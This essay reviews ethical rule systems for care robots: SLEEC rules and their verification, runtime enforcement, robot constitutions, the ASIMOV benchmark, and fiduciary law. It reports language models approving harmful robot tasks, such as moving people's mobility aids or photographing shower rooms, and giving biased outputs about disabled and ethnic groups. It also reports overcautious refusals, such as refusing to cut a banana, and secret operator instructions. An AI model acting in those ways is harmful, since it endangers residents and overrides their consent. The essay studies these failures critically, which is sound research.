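| 3. Checking | Software searches for faults and people repair them | The stakeholders whom a fault concerns |
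| 4. Building in | Engineers turn the rules into training data and guardrails | No outside group named |
| 5. Verification | Software compares a model of the robot with the rules | No outside group named |

Lawyers and patients can take part in writing the rules, and may return when a check finds a fault. Nurses are not on the list for stage 2, though they could join as experts on the robot's field of work. After stage 3, the engineers work alone. If any stage fails permanently, for instance because the stakeholders cannot agree, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a positive outcome, and any honest consultation should allow for it.

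Their example is ALMI, a prototype for the home of someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It uses a TIAGo robot, the same model as the hospital porter in the Delft project. ALMI helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The team chose these two tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

Listing the capabilities already raises moral questions. A camera that can detect a fall can also film visitors, and a robot that can tell when somebody is unwell should have a way to get help. The principles can also add capabilities. Because the robot should respect its user's autonomy, the ALMI team enabled it to check whether the user is busy before it announces a meal, and to check whether a fallen user agrees to a call.

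Because a robot cannot sense autonomy, ALMI uses spoken assent, detected by speech recognition, as a proxy for it. Much of the system's ethics depends on this substitution. MedEthEx, the Andersons' adviser on refused treatment, took into account whether a patient's decision was fully autonomous, whereas ALMI registers only whether the user has assented. It therefore cannot distinguish a clear-headed man who wants to be left alone from a confused man who thinks he is in bed.

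### Three rules for a home-care robot

A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that within so many minutes, unless a condition holds, then do something else". The trigger is an event, such as a smoke alarm. The conditions are measures, which the robot looks up when it needs them, such as whether the user is busy. The "unless" part is the exception clause, and a rule may have several or none. These are the three rules that Calinescu and colleagues publish for ALMI:

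| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied: RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents: no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

A lawyer or a nurse can read these rules without training in programming. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but problems arise when two apply at once.

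Suppose the robot finds a man on the floor at 12:00 and he refuses help. R3 bars an emergency call until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm goes off, and R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot cannot follow both rules.

These times come from the paper's table of rules, which sets the bar at four minutes, although the text gives three. The rules clash more often with the longer bar. If the bar lasts *b* minutes and the alarm sounds *t* minutes into it, the robot has no permitted moment to call when *t* + 2 < *b*. This rules out a call for any alarm in the first two minutes of a four-minute bar, but only for one in the first minute of a three-minute bar. If the alarm sounds later, the robot still has time to call once the bar ends.

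The paper's repair cuts the bar on calling to one minute, so *t* + 2 is always larger than *b* and the clash disappears. But it also shortens the time the man's refusal holds in every fall, including those without a fire. Once the minute is up, R3 neither forbids a call nor requires one.

The team could have resolved the clash in other ways. It could have kept the four-minute bar and let a smoke alarm override the refusal. Calinescu and colleagues do give the smoke alarm priority in their account of how the rules are built into the robot, which makes the shorter bar unnecessary. The team could also have separated calling an ambulance from calling the fire brigade, which the rules treat as one action, since a man who refuses an ambulance has not refused the fire brigade. Software can find the clash, but choosing between these repairs means deciding how much a refusal should count, and the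 people who will live with the robot have a claim to take part in that decision.

### A man who cannot answer

Now suppose the man has hit his head and is unconscious. He has not assented, so the exception in R3 applies and the robot must not call for help, just as if he had refused.

A checking tool finds this fault, and the paper repairs it by adding a new measure, userResponsive. The prohibition now applies only when someone responds but does not assent. If the person does not respond, the robot has to call within four minutes. This takes the team back to stage 1, because the robot must now be able to ask the man whether he is okay and recognise whether he reacts.

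The repaired rule handles the unconscious man but not some other cases. A man who has had a stroke may only be able to groan. If the robot counts the groan as a response, he is responsive and has not assented, so the robot must not call for one minute. After that it may call, but it no longer has to call within four minutes, because the exception replaced that duty. The same applies to a person with dementia who says no out of confusion.

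Many people would turn to the family at this point. A participant in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, said that using robots to help patients in bed would need a relative's consent if the patient had dementia. The ALMI rule does not provide for consulting a relative, and four minutes is too little time to find one. The grammar could easily include a measure that records what the user and the family agreed in advance. The agreement could cover the choices that the ACCOMPANY focus groups left to the user, such as whom the robot calls.

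### Two kinds of check

Different tools found the two faults in R3. One, SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs. It translates them into a mathematical model of events in time and looks for pairs that no robot could always obey together, as with the smoke alarm. It also reports any rule that is redundant because obeying another always satisfies it.

LEGOS-SLEEC checks all the rules together and needs more input from people, who specify what must never happen and what the robot must always be able to do. It then searches for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys every rule but the harm still happens. If it finds one, the rules are insufficient. The rules are too restrictive if they prevent something the robot must be able to do, such as calling for help for an unconscious man.

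The tool's findings depend on those lists. It could report the unconscious man only because somebody had stated that the robot must be able to call for him. The tool will pass the repaired rule if nobody thinks to include the man who groans.

The best guard against such gaps is a varied group of people. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) assembled a group of eight, including a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist and two engineers, who wrote 233 rules for several systems. The tool and its developers found 40 faults, about one for every six rules. The participants found the language harder to use than it looks. The software did not flag typing errors or undefined terms, so they often had to guess what was wrong.

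The developers then simplified the reports. For the clash between the fall and the smoke alarm, the old version listed 15 measures and the new one lists only the three that matter. All four people who tried both versions solved their problems faster with the new one, but each used the two versions on different systems, so the test gives little idea of how much time the tool saves. Neither group included a nurse or a patient.

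### Building the rules in and verifying the design

In stage 4, the engineers train the robot on examples that obey or break the rules, such as falls with and without assent. They also add guardrails that monitor events and block forbidden actions while the robot is running. These guardrails are separate from the robot's main software, so a care provider can change a rule about consent without retraining the robot.

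Small errors at this stage can undo earlier work. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for the repaired fall rule as preventing a call for help unless the person assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. That wording omits the new condition about responsiveness. A programmer who followed it literally would again stop the robot from calling for help when a man is unconscious. The wording may only be a loose summary of correct code, but the lawyers and patients who might object to it are no longer involved at this stage.

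Verification catches a different kind of mistake. In the paper's example, the engineers have designed ALMI to finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The tool compares a model of this design with R3 and produces a scenario in which the robot breaks the rule. The robot is fetching ingredients when its user falls. It takes three minutes to drop the task and two more to obtain assent and call, so the call comes after five minutes instead of four. Because the rule itself is sound, discussion among ethicists would not have exposed the problem. Other software can translate a verified model into the robot's code, which removes one opportunity for human error.

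### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making a robot follow its rules from moment to moment. Its example is an imagined robot in a rehabilitation centre that works with patients who have diabetes, demonstrating exercises, bringing meals and reading each patient's pulse and glucose trends from a smartwatch.

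The robot's ordinary software plans its work, and a separate program, the enforcer, does four things:

1. It translates sensor readings into conditions that appear in the rules, such as "the room is too warm".
2. It works out which obligations follow.
3. It translates each obligation into tasks.
4. It sends the tasks to the robot, where they override whatever the robot had planned.

The nine rules cover the start of training, the exercises, meals and requests for data. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she has to wait, but if her glucose is low, it gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. If she wants privacy during training, it closes the door. If the room is also too warm, it first asks whether the door may stay open.

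The team tested the enforcer on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it produced the expected obligation in every one. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104. The delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stays well within practical limits for rule sets of the size researchers have published so far.

For these tests, a small wheeled robot ran a program that simulated the sensor readings and the tasks. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. Time limits do not work on ARI yet, so it cannot enforce the one-minute rest between exercises or alert a nurse if a patient has not woken for a meal after five minutes.

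### A perfect score for the wrong answer

The expected answers in the 750 cases came from the rules themselves, so the result is good evidence that the enforcer follows its rules but no evidence that the rules are right. The enforcer could also have scored 750 out of 750 with rules under which the robot never called a nurse.

The exercise rule shows how much this matters. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The rule then has three exceptions, in this order:

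1. If she did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks what she would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

What happens to a patient in pain depends on how the exceptions combine. The enforcer follows a reading that Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, derived from the meaning of "unless". They treat each exception as an exception to the one before it. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the trigger, *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the conditions of the exceptions, and *O*<sub>0</sub>, *O*<sub>1</sub>, *O*<sub>2</sub> are the matching obligations, then:

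*C*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> and … and *C*<sub>i</sub> and not *C*<sub>i+1</sub> → *O*<sub>i</sub>

The robot goes down the list and stops at the first condition that is false, and any later exceptions have no effect. Applied to a patient with a physical problem, the formula gives these results:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |
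| Yes | No | Encourages her |
| No | Either | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

If a patient stops early because her knee hurts, the robot therefore tells her to keep going, and if she finishes in pain, it gives her another exercise. Either response would count as a success in testing. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting a session. They add that the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe problems. This is a fair reason not to call a nurse for every sore muscle, but it hardly justifies encouraging a patient after the robot has registered that the exercises hurt her.

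The mealtime rule has a similar gap. Its last exception has the robot alert the nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but this comes after exceptions for patients who are asleep and in the dreaming phase of sleep. A patient at the same risk who is awake and not ready to eat only gets a reminder. The robot's general health monitoring might still raise an alarm, but the mealtime rule doesn't trigger one in this case.

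Calinescu and colleagues describe a different convention, in which the outermost exception whose condition is true decides. The physical problem would then apparently suspend the session whatever else had happened. Two robots can thus get opposite instructions from the same English sentence. For example, a rule for a patient who refuses her medicine might read, "Ask again in half an hour, unless she understands what she is refusing, in which case record it, unless missing the dose is dangerous, in which case tell the nurse." Under the enforcer's reading, the robot asks a confused patient who refuses insulin again in half an hour, because she doesn't understand what she is refusing and the search stops at that first exception. Under the other reading, the robot tells the nurse, because missing the dose is dangerous. Anyone who asks nurses to approve such rules should therefore show them what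 the robot would do in particular cases, as well as the sentences.

### Who approved the rules

To validate the nine rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics in computer science and related fields, whom they chose because they were easy to reach and knew the subject. All four had published on SLEEC. No patient, nurse, doctor or physiotherapist took part.

The academics improved the rules. For example, they worked on the conflict between a closed door and a warm room. One also proposed that the robot encourage patients who complain of being tired while exercising, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. That rule may suit most people, but these patients have diabetes, and tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar. A diabetes nurse would probably have wanted the robot to check the glucose reading before encouraging them.

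The experts also disagreed about the rule on data. If somebody asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares it unless the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised, in which case it refuses and explains why. The team had recorded this exception as protecting the patient's autonomy. One expert objected that it only states a legal requirement, while two others thought it does preserve autonomy. The team sided with the first and changed the record to list privacy.

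The dispute over the reason for the exception makes no difference to what the robot does until somebody revises the rules. Suppose the law changes to let a clinic pass a patient's data to an insurer without asking her. An engineer can delete the exception if it merely restated the old law, but if it protects the patient's control over her own affairs, the clinic still has a reason to ask. The two views are compatible, since laws often require consent to protect autonomy. It would have been sensible to record both reasons, and to ask a lawyer and some patients before dropping either.

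The team could test the rules better by showing a sample of the same 750 cases to nurses, physiotherapists and patients, without revealing the robot's answers, and asking what the robot should do. Agreement with the robot's answers would be evidence about the rules, and participants would quickly bring up the painful knee.

### What the robot has to perceive

All these checks assume that the conditions in the rules are true when the robot records them as true. Some conditions are easy to establish, such as whether it is mealtime. But the nine rules also require the robot to determine whether a patient is dreaming, is "particularly distressed" or cares about privacy, which would be difficult even for a person.

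Even simple conditions involve decisions. In the enforcer's code, a room counts as too warm at 26 degrees Celsius or above. An older patient who feels the cold might disagree, but the rule the experts read does not include the number. Shim and Arkin faced a similar choice with their seat sensor, which can lose track of a patient who only shifts her weight. Their robot waits for a set time before it registers that she has left. A longer wait reduces false alarms but delays the response when she has left.

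Assent also raises a problem of timing. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may last for days or weeks, whereas a robot updates its readings many times a second. A patient who agreed on Monday to share her data should not have to agree again every time the software runs, but a man who said at noon that he did not need help may have changed his mind five minutes later. Each kind of consent therefore needs its own period of validity, which the rules for ALMI do not specify.

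If a sensor is wrong, the robot can follow a verified rule and still do harm. When the camera misses a man on the floor behind the sofa, no HumanOnFloor event occurs, so the fall rule never applies. When speech recognition mistakes "no" for "yes", the robot calls an ambulance that the person refused.

A missing sensor reading can be as bad as a wrong one, and its effect depends on which facts the program stores. Troquard and colleagues describe a nursing-home robot that opens the curtains when a person asks. If the person is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless the person is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The program stores whether the person is dressed, and treats anything it has no record of as false. If the camera fails, the robot therefore treats the person as undressed and keeps the curtains closed, unless it has a record that the person is highly distressed.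 If the program stored whether the person is undressed instead, the robot would open the curtains after the same failure.

That default is sensible for curtains, but it would be dangerous in the original ALMI fall rule. If the microphone broke, the robot would have no record of assent and would not call for help, even if the man was shouting for it. The repaired rule avoids this failure if the robot also has no record of a response, because it then treats him as unresponsive and calls.

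One remedy is to let the robot answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", and to write a rule for that case. If it is unsure whether to open the curtains, it could keep them closed and ask again. If it is unsure whether a man on the floor needs help, it could call someone who can speak to him through the robot or come to the door. The care provider would have to keep someone available for such calls and tell the user in advance that a stranger may speak through the robot.

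## Ethical instructions for robots run by language models

Rules like those written for ALMI work only for events specified in advance, such as a fall or a smoke alarm. Robots run by large language models, the software behind chatbots, can attempt whatever someone asks for in ordinary words. Developers can't list every possible request, so they have begun to give these robots general instructions in English and rely on the model to apply them.

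### How the robot picks an action

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a widely used method called SayCan. Engineers give the robot a set of actions, each with a short description such as "go to the table". When someone makes a request, the language model calculates how likely each description is as a continuation of it. The robot multiplies this by its chance of completing the action from where it is, and carries out the action with the highest product:

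score(*a*) = *p*(*a* | request) × *p*(success | *a*, current state)

Suppose a night worker in a care home asks the robot to move a resident's walking frame to the door so that the resident stays in bed. With made-up numbers, "pick up the frame" might score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and "ask the resident" 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the robot takes the frame. Neither factor measures whether the robot should take it, and an ethical objection makes a difference only if it happens to lower the first probability.

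Other systems have the model break a request into steps or write code for it. Vision-language models also use camera images. These methods make a robot more flexible, but they can remove the fixed list of actions that a nurse or an ethicist could have reviewed one by one.

A list of forbidden requests would not solve the problem. A ban on taking walking frames would not cover wheelchairs, glasses or a heavy chair pushed against the bed, while a ban on moving anything a resident needs would stop the robot from clearing the floor for the cleaner. The resident herself may also have asked for the frame to go by the door.

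### One request, four guardrails

Developers can start by training the model on many good and bad responses until it produces more of the good ones. A model trained on examples of improper restraint might refuse to move the frame. If it moves the frame anyway, the care home can do little, because staff can't inspect what the model has learned or retrain it.

They can also write instructions, often called a constitution, and add them to the start of every request. The home could add a rule that the robot must not put a walking aid out of its owner's reach unless she agrees. Staff and residents can read the rule and change it within minutes. But the model still has to recognise when the rule applies. If the worker only says "put that by the door", the model has to work out from the camera image that the resident will no longer be able to reach her walking aid.

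*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "safety brain", a second model that reviews the main model's plan before the robot moves. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, have not built the whole system, but they tested the reviewing step on seven bad commands for a self-driving vehicle, such as ignoring a stop sign. The reviewer caught five of the seven without a constitution or extra prompting, and all seven with some constitutions. However, a reviewer that rejected every command would also have caught all seven, even though it would be useless in a care home.

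Finally, engineers can limit the robot's force and speed in the software that drives its motors, so that the limits hold whatever the language model outputs. These limits help prevent the robot from hurting the resident when it reaches past her. They don't stop it from slowly and gently carrying away her walking frame, and she may fall if she gets up at night without it.

A good nurse would recognise the request as a form of restraint and ask why the resident keeps getting up. She may need the toilet. None of the four guardrails would prompt that question unless somebody has told the robot to refer such requests to a nurse. A SLEEC rule could enforce the referral, but only for the aids named in the rule.

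### What chatbots approved in 2023

Azeem and colleagues put a similar request to four chatbots in use in December 2023: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's CoPilot (GPT-4), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and HuggingChat (Llama 2). They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and a vision system, then asked it to rate a list of tasks, including 31 harmful ones, as acceptable or unacceptable.

HuggingChat accepted 10 harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and CoPilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner, with no sign that the owners had agreed. The researchers note that many wheelchair users compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs.

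The chatbots were doing the job of a reviewing model, so the result shows that the third guardrail can fail. If a care home had used any one of them to plan and any other to review, both would have approved the task.

The wording of a task also affected whether the chatbots accepted it. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Staff worried about falls might give that instruction in good faith, but the people in the shower would still need protection from it.

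The researchers count a model as unsafe if it fails once, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. All four models were unsafe by that standard, which is suitable for deciding whether to let a machine near patients. But the results give little indication of how often a robot would fail, because each chatbot rated the tasks only once under each version of the prompt, and no robot carried them out. The chatbots misjudged about a fifth of all tasks when the prompt asked only how difficult each one was, and about an eighth when it also asked whether the task was acceptable. A brief instruction to consider ethics therefore seems to help, but not nearly enough.

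### Who gets a sad face and who gets asked to help

The same study tested how two language models, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and Mistral 7B (a small open model), treated different groups of people. The researchers inserted descriptions such as "a blind person" into robot tasks and, as in SayCan, calculated how likely each model was to choose each option.

| Robot's task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
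|---|---|---|
| Choose a facial expression | Sadness for blind, paralysed and amputee people | Sadness for paralysed, old and elderly people; disgust for Muslim, Jewish, Christian and Iraqi people |
| Decide how far to trust a co-worker | Low trust in blind and paralysed people | Low trust in several groups, including Black and non-speaking people |
| Choose who should help carry a heavy box | Almost always the non-disabled person | More often the disabled person |
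| Judge somebody's security risk | Rarely high | High for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people |

GPT-3.5 also generally chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one to cook dinner, whatever the disability, including deafness, which does not stop anyone from cooking. It predicted that a "gypsy" person would have a dirty room, but not that a "Romani" person would. Both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "gypsy" a slur. A careless choice of words in a resident's file could therefore change how a robot treats her.

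The two models tended to make opposite choices about whom to ask for help with the heavy box. If a manufacturer replaced one with the other in a software update, the robot would start asking different people for help, even though no one in the home had decided that it should.

Azeem and colleagues point out that disabled people experience pity as a slight. A companion robot might show a sad face to the same resident every morning, so the expression matters even if it seems trivial next to security checks.

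One remedy is to leave personal characteristics out of the prompt. This works for ethnicity and religion in most tasks, but a care robot may need to know that a resident is blind. Staff could instead enter what she needs, such as "say aloud where you have put things", without mentioning her blindness. This approach would still need to be tested for bias, because the model might infer from the instruction that she is blind.

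All these models are old by now, and the results should not be read as error rates for current robots.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A constitution needs rules from somewhere. Sermanet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write them from pictures of situations that could go wrong:

1. The researchers took an ordinary picture of a home or office, filmed by a robot or by a person with a head-mounted camera.
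2. Gemini suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it to the picture.
3. Gemini invented jobs that the robot might be doing there. For each job it wrote good, bad and neutral instructions, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. To assemble a constitution, software went through the rules and added only those that neither repeated an earlier rule nor created an ethical conflict.
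5. To amend a rule, a language model invented a case in which it gave the wrong result, then rewrote it to handle the case. It could do this up to ten times.

The researchers illustrate the last step with science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human being. A robot that obeyed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

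The ASIMOV benchmark tests such constitutions on altered pictures, situations based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and written dilemmas, some from science fiction. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and the model has to say whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgments.

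In a second version of the test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. This shows how much guidance comes from the constitution itself. They compared 339 constitutions this way, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows some of the results.

| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary test | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
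| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Hippocratic oath | 1,860 | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two tests. The ordinary test would matter more to a care home, and there the best-known result falls to a gain of about four percentage points over having no constitution. Part of that gain may be luck, since the best of 339 constitutions on one set of questions will usually do somewhat worse on another. The researchers acknowledge that the model without a constitution also had to answer a vaguer question.

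A score of 87.7% means that the model misjudged about one instruction in eight. In a live demonstration, it correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. The benchmark counts all mistakes equally, although refusing to cut a banana would only inconvenience someone who needs help with breakfast, while allowing a knife to be used on a hand could cause serious injury.

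Sermanet and colleagues say that people should carefully review a constitution before using it, but the winning one is about as long as a short novel, and a ward sister would not have time to review it. The 32-rule version scores only two points lower on average and is short enough to discuss at a meeting. A two-line constitution about what a good person would do reached 88.8% on the ordinary test after one amendment, but fell to 61.3% with reversed values. Further amendments do not always help. Five rounds raised one generated constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

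The Hippocratic oath, the professional code in these results, did only slightly better than no constitution on the ordinary test. This is weak evidence against professional ethics as a guardrail, because the oath was written for doctors and the questions were mostly about household and workplace accidents. They included little on confidentiality or refused treatment, where a medical code should help. Nobody seems to have comparably tested a modern nursing code on nursing cases.

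### Who judged what was desirable

The scored part of the benchmark contains 2,273 instructions, and human voters supplied 1,140 labels. The paper's main text does not describe the voters, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them had lived or worked in a care home. Sermanet and colleagues argue that voters should represent the people a robot will serve, because a factory and a hospital need different rules. Collecting votes from many groups was beyond the scope of their work, and they expect each organisation that uses a constitution to do it.

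The generated rule "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision" would stop a delivery robot from opening doors on its own, but the researchers point out that a healthcare establishment might want a human supervisor at all times. Another rule is "I should communicate any potential issues or concerns to the appropriate personnel." It doesn't specify who the appropriate personnel are, and the professions differ on this. A robot whose patient has refused a tablet could obey the rule by telling the nurse, the prison officer or the benefits agency.

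### Newer tests of danger

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), DeepMind researchers updated the benchmark to ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos of developing dangers and tests whether a model respects a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much it can carry. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, the models tested on ASIMOV-2.0 understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about a particular robot's limits, and small models that run on the robot itself did worse than large ones in a data centre. A home that keeps its camera images on the robot to protect residents' privacy may therefore have to accept a model that is worse at spotting danger.

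According to *ARC*, Google added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* describes the test as necessary but insufficient, because it does not settle what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. Most of the problem with the walking frame is settling what it is authorised to do where it is used.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *EmbodiSafety* that tests built on rule following and yes-or-no judgments don't adequately measure whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences. The longer tasks are closer to what care requires, because moving a walking frame two metres looks harmless in a snapshot and becomes dangerous only when its owner wakes up.

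These newer tests concern physical danger. They do not show whether current models still trust blind people less or show paralysed people a sad face, so researchers need to repeat the discrimination tests with the models that manufacturers now use.

### How people judge what the robot says

A robot can choose the right action and still say something hurtful. *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (2024) reports on 17 employees who used a robotic wellbeing coach equipped with a language model for four weeks. In a focus group, they judged the robot's language in various scenarios and listed what such a coach should and shouldn't say.

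They wanted it to ask deep questions about feelings and to show that it understood the emotional context. They also wanted it to ask a follow-up question before assuming anything about a person, to avoid bias and stereotypes.

The last request would make a good instruction for a medicine robot. If a patient says no, the robot should ask why before it treats the refusal as forgetfulness. The other two are harder to apply in care. A robot that asks deeper questions collects more intimate data, which participants in the Cambridge workshops did not want an employer to see, and a person who finds it hard to speak may want fewer questions. Showing empathy may comfort an employee who knows she is talking to a machine, but it could mislead someone with dementia.

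The seventeen office workers had at least used the robot for weeks before judging it, but their views can't establish what a nursing home resident wants to hear.

### Could a community write the instructions?

Chatbot developers have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The method built on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and developers then train it on the results.

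According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public submitted guidelines and voted on them. The researchers then selected guidelines based on the votes, rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) names the four researchers who turned the public's statements into a constitution. The participants had real influence over the content but did not write the final text.

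*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as the one trained on Anthropic's, or better. This answers the worry that public involvement would ruin a model, but it does not show that the model did what people had asked for. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

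*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Majorities do sometimes consider the needs of minorities. One of the public's principles favoured answers that are accessible to people with disabilities, and Anthropic's own constitution had no close equivalent. But most voters lose nothing by supporting accessibility. A vote on whether staff may move walking frames out of the way would be different, because residents who walk unaided would gain a clear corridor while those who need the frames would lose their independence.

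The exercise would also be different for a robot in a care setting. A chatbot's user can usually ignore a bad answer, but a resident cannot ignore a robot that has taken her walking frame. Many of the people most affected would need help to use an online voting site, and the helper might be the carer whose requests the rules are supposed to limit. Some norms should not be put to a vote. Residents cannot vote to remove a neighbour's right to confidentiality, and a nurse is still bound by her professional duties whatever rules the constitution contains.

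A care home has an advantage over Anthropic, which trains one model for millions of people, because the home can change the text placed before its own robot's requests without retraining the model. This works only if the manufacturer lets the home read and edit that text, including any of the manufacturer's own instructions that take priority.

A care home could adapt the ASIMOV method by asking residents, relatives and staff to judge a few hundred short cases from their own home, such as a resident refusing a tablet or a request to move someone's walking frame. Software could then report which of several short constitutions best matched each group's answers. Separate results would show if staff were outvoting wheelchair users. Few people with dementia could judge written cases, but their reactions in trials could also count.

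Whatever the result, each resident should keep her veto over her own body and belongings, so the robot would leave the frame beside the bed unless she agreed to have it moved. The night worker would still be responsible for a resident who gets up at three and might fall, so the home would need to decide whom the robot calls when it refuses and make sure somebody comes.

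## Fiduciary duties and whose interests a robot serves

A care home that can edit its robot's instructions can use them to serve its own interests. It could tell the robot to recommend the home's own physiotherapist, or to change the subject whenever a resident talks about moving out. The manufacturer could do the same through instructions that neither residents nor staff can read. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that secret instructions from the company that deploys an AI agent may violate the principle of loyalty if they conflict with the user's instructions. That principle comes from fiduciary law, which protects people who must rely on someone else's judgment.

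### What a fiduciary owes

The law has no single definition of a fiduciary. The Federal Court of Australia's *Breach of fiduciary duty*, a judge's speech, recommends a practical test. A person is a fiduciary if, and as far as, he has taken on a responsibility that entitles somebody else to expect him to put her interests before his own and before any third party's. Typically she depends on his judgment, cannot easily check it, and has given him power, property or private information. He then owes her several things:

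- **Loyalty**: he acts in her interest and does not profit from his position without her permission.
- **Care**: he informs himself properly before he decides anything for her.
- **Confidentiality**: he uses what she tells him only for the purpose she told him for.
- **Disclosure**: he tells her what she needs to know, above all about his own conflicts of interest.

Unlike a fiduciary duty, a contract lets each side pursue its own interests as long as it keeps to the terms. A care home's contract with a robot company might require a medicine reminder at eight o'clock, but it can't cover every conversation the robot will have. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains fiduciary duties partly as a way to fill such gaps. It adds that a user's consent to the terms is not enough if the operator owes her loyalty.

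An ordinary duty of care is less demanding than a fiduciary duty. A driver must take care not to run over a pedestrian, but does not have to put the pedestrian's interests first. A claim for carelessness also normally requires some damage, whereas disloyalty can be a wrong even if it causes none. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who breaches her duty by investing trust money in a venture from which she personally profits, even if the venture succeeds. By the same reasoning, a robot company would be disloyal if it took secret payments for recommending a hearing aid, even if the hearing aid was excellent.

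### Why Canada and Australia disagree about doctors

Doctors are the standard example in writing on fiduciary AI, but courts disagree about the extent to which doctors are fiduciaries. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), a woman who had stopped taking thyroid pills on her new doctor's advice began to worry about her earlier treatment and asked for her complete file. The doctor handed over her own notes but withheld reports from other physicians because she thought the reports belonged to those physicians.

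The court ordered the doctor to provide the rest of the records. It held that doctors are fiduciaries who owe their patients loyalty, confidentiality and proper disclosure. The doctor owns the physical records but holds the information in them for the patient's benefit, much as a trustee would. Patients can therefore inspect and copy whatever the doctor considered in treating them. The doctor may refuse if disclosure would probably do substantial harm to the patient's health or harm a third party, but must be able to justify the refusal in court.

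In *Breen v. Williams* (1996), the High Court of Australia ruled against a woman with leaking breast implants who wanted a surgeon's notes so that she could join a lawsuit in the United States. The surgeon had offered to release them if she gave up any claim against him, and later offered a written report instead. The judges considered a doctor's main duty to be reasonable skill and care, and saw no general duty of loyalty. They reasoned that trustees, lawyers and company directors act on behalf of somebody else, while a doctor treating a patient does his own job.

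Two of the judges added that Australian fiduciary law forbids a fiduciary from taking an unauthorised benefit or entering a position of conflict, but imposes no positive duties, such as a duty to hand over records. Two others thought that a doctor with a financial stake in a hospital or pathology laboratory might become a fiduciary because of that conflict of interest.

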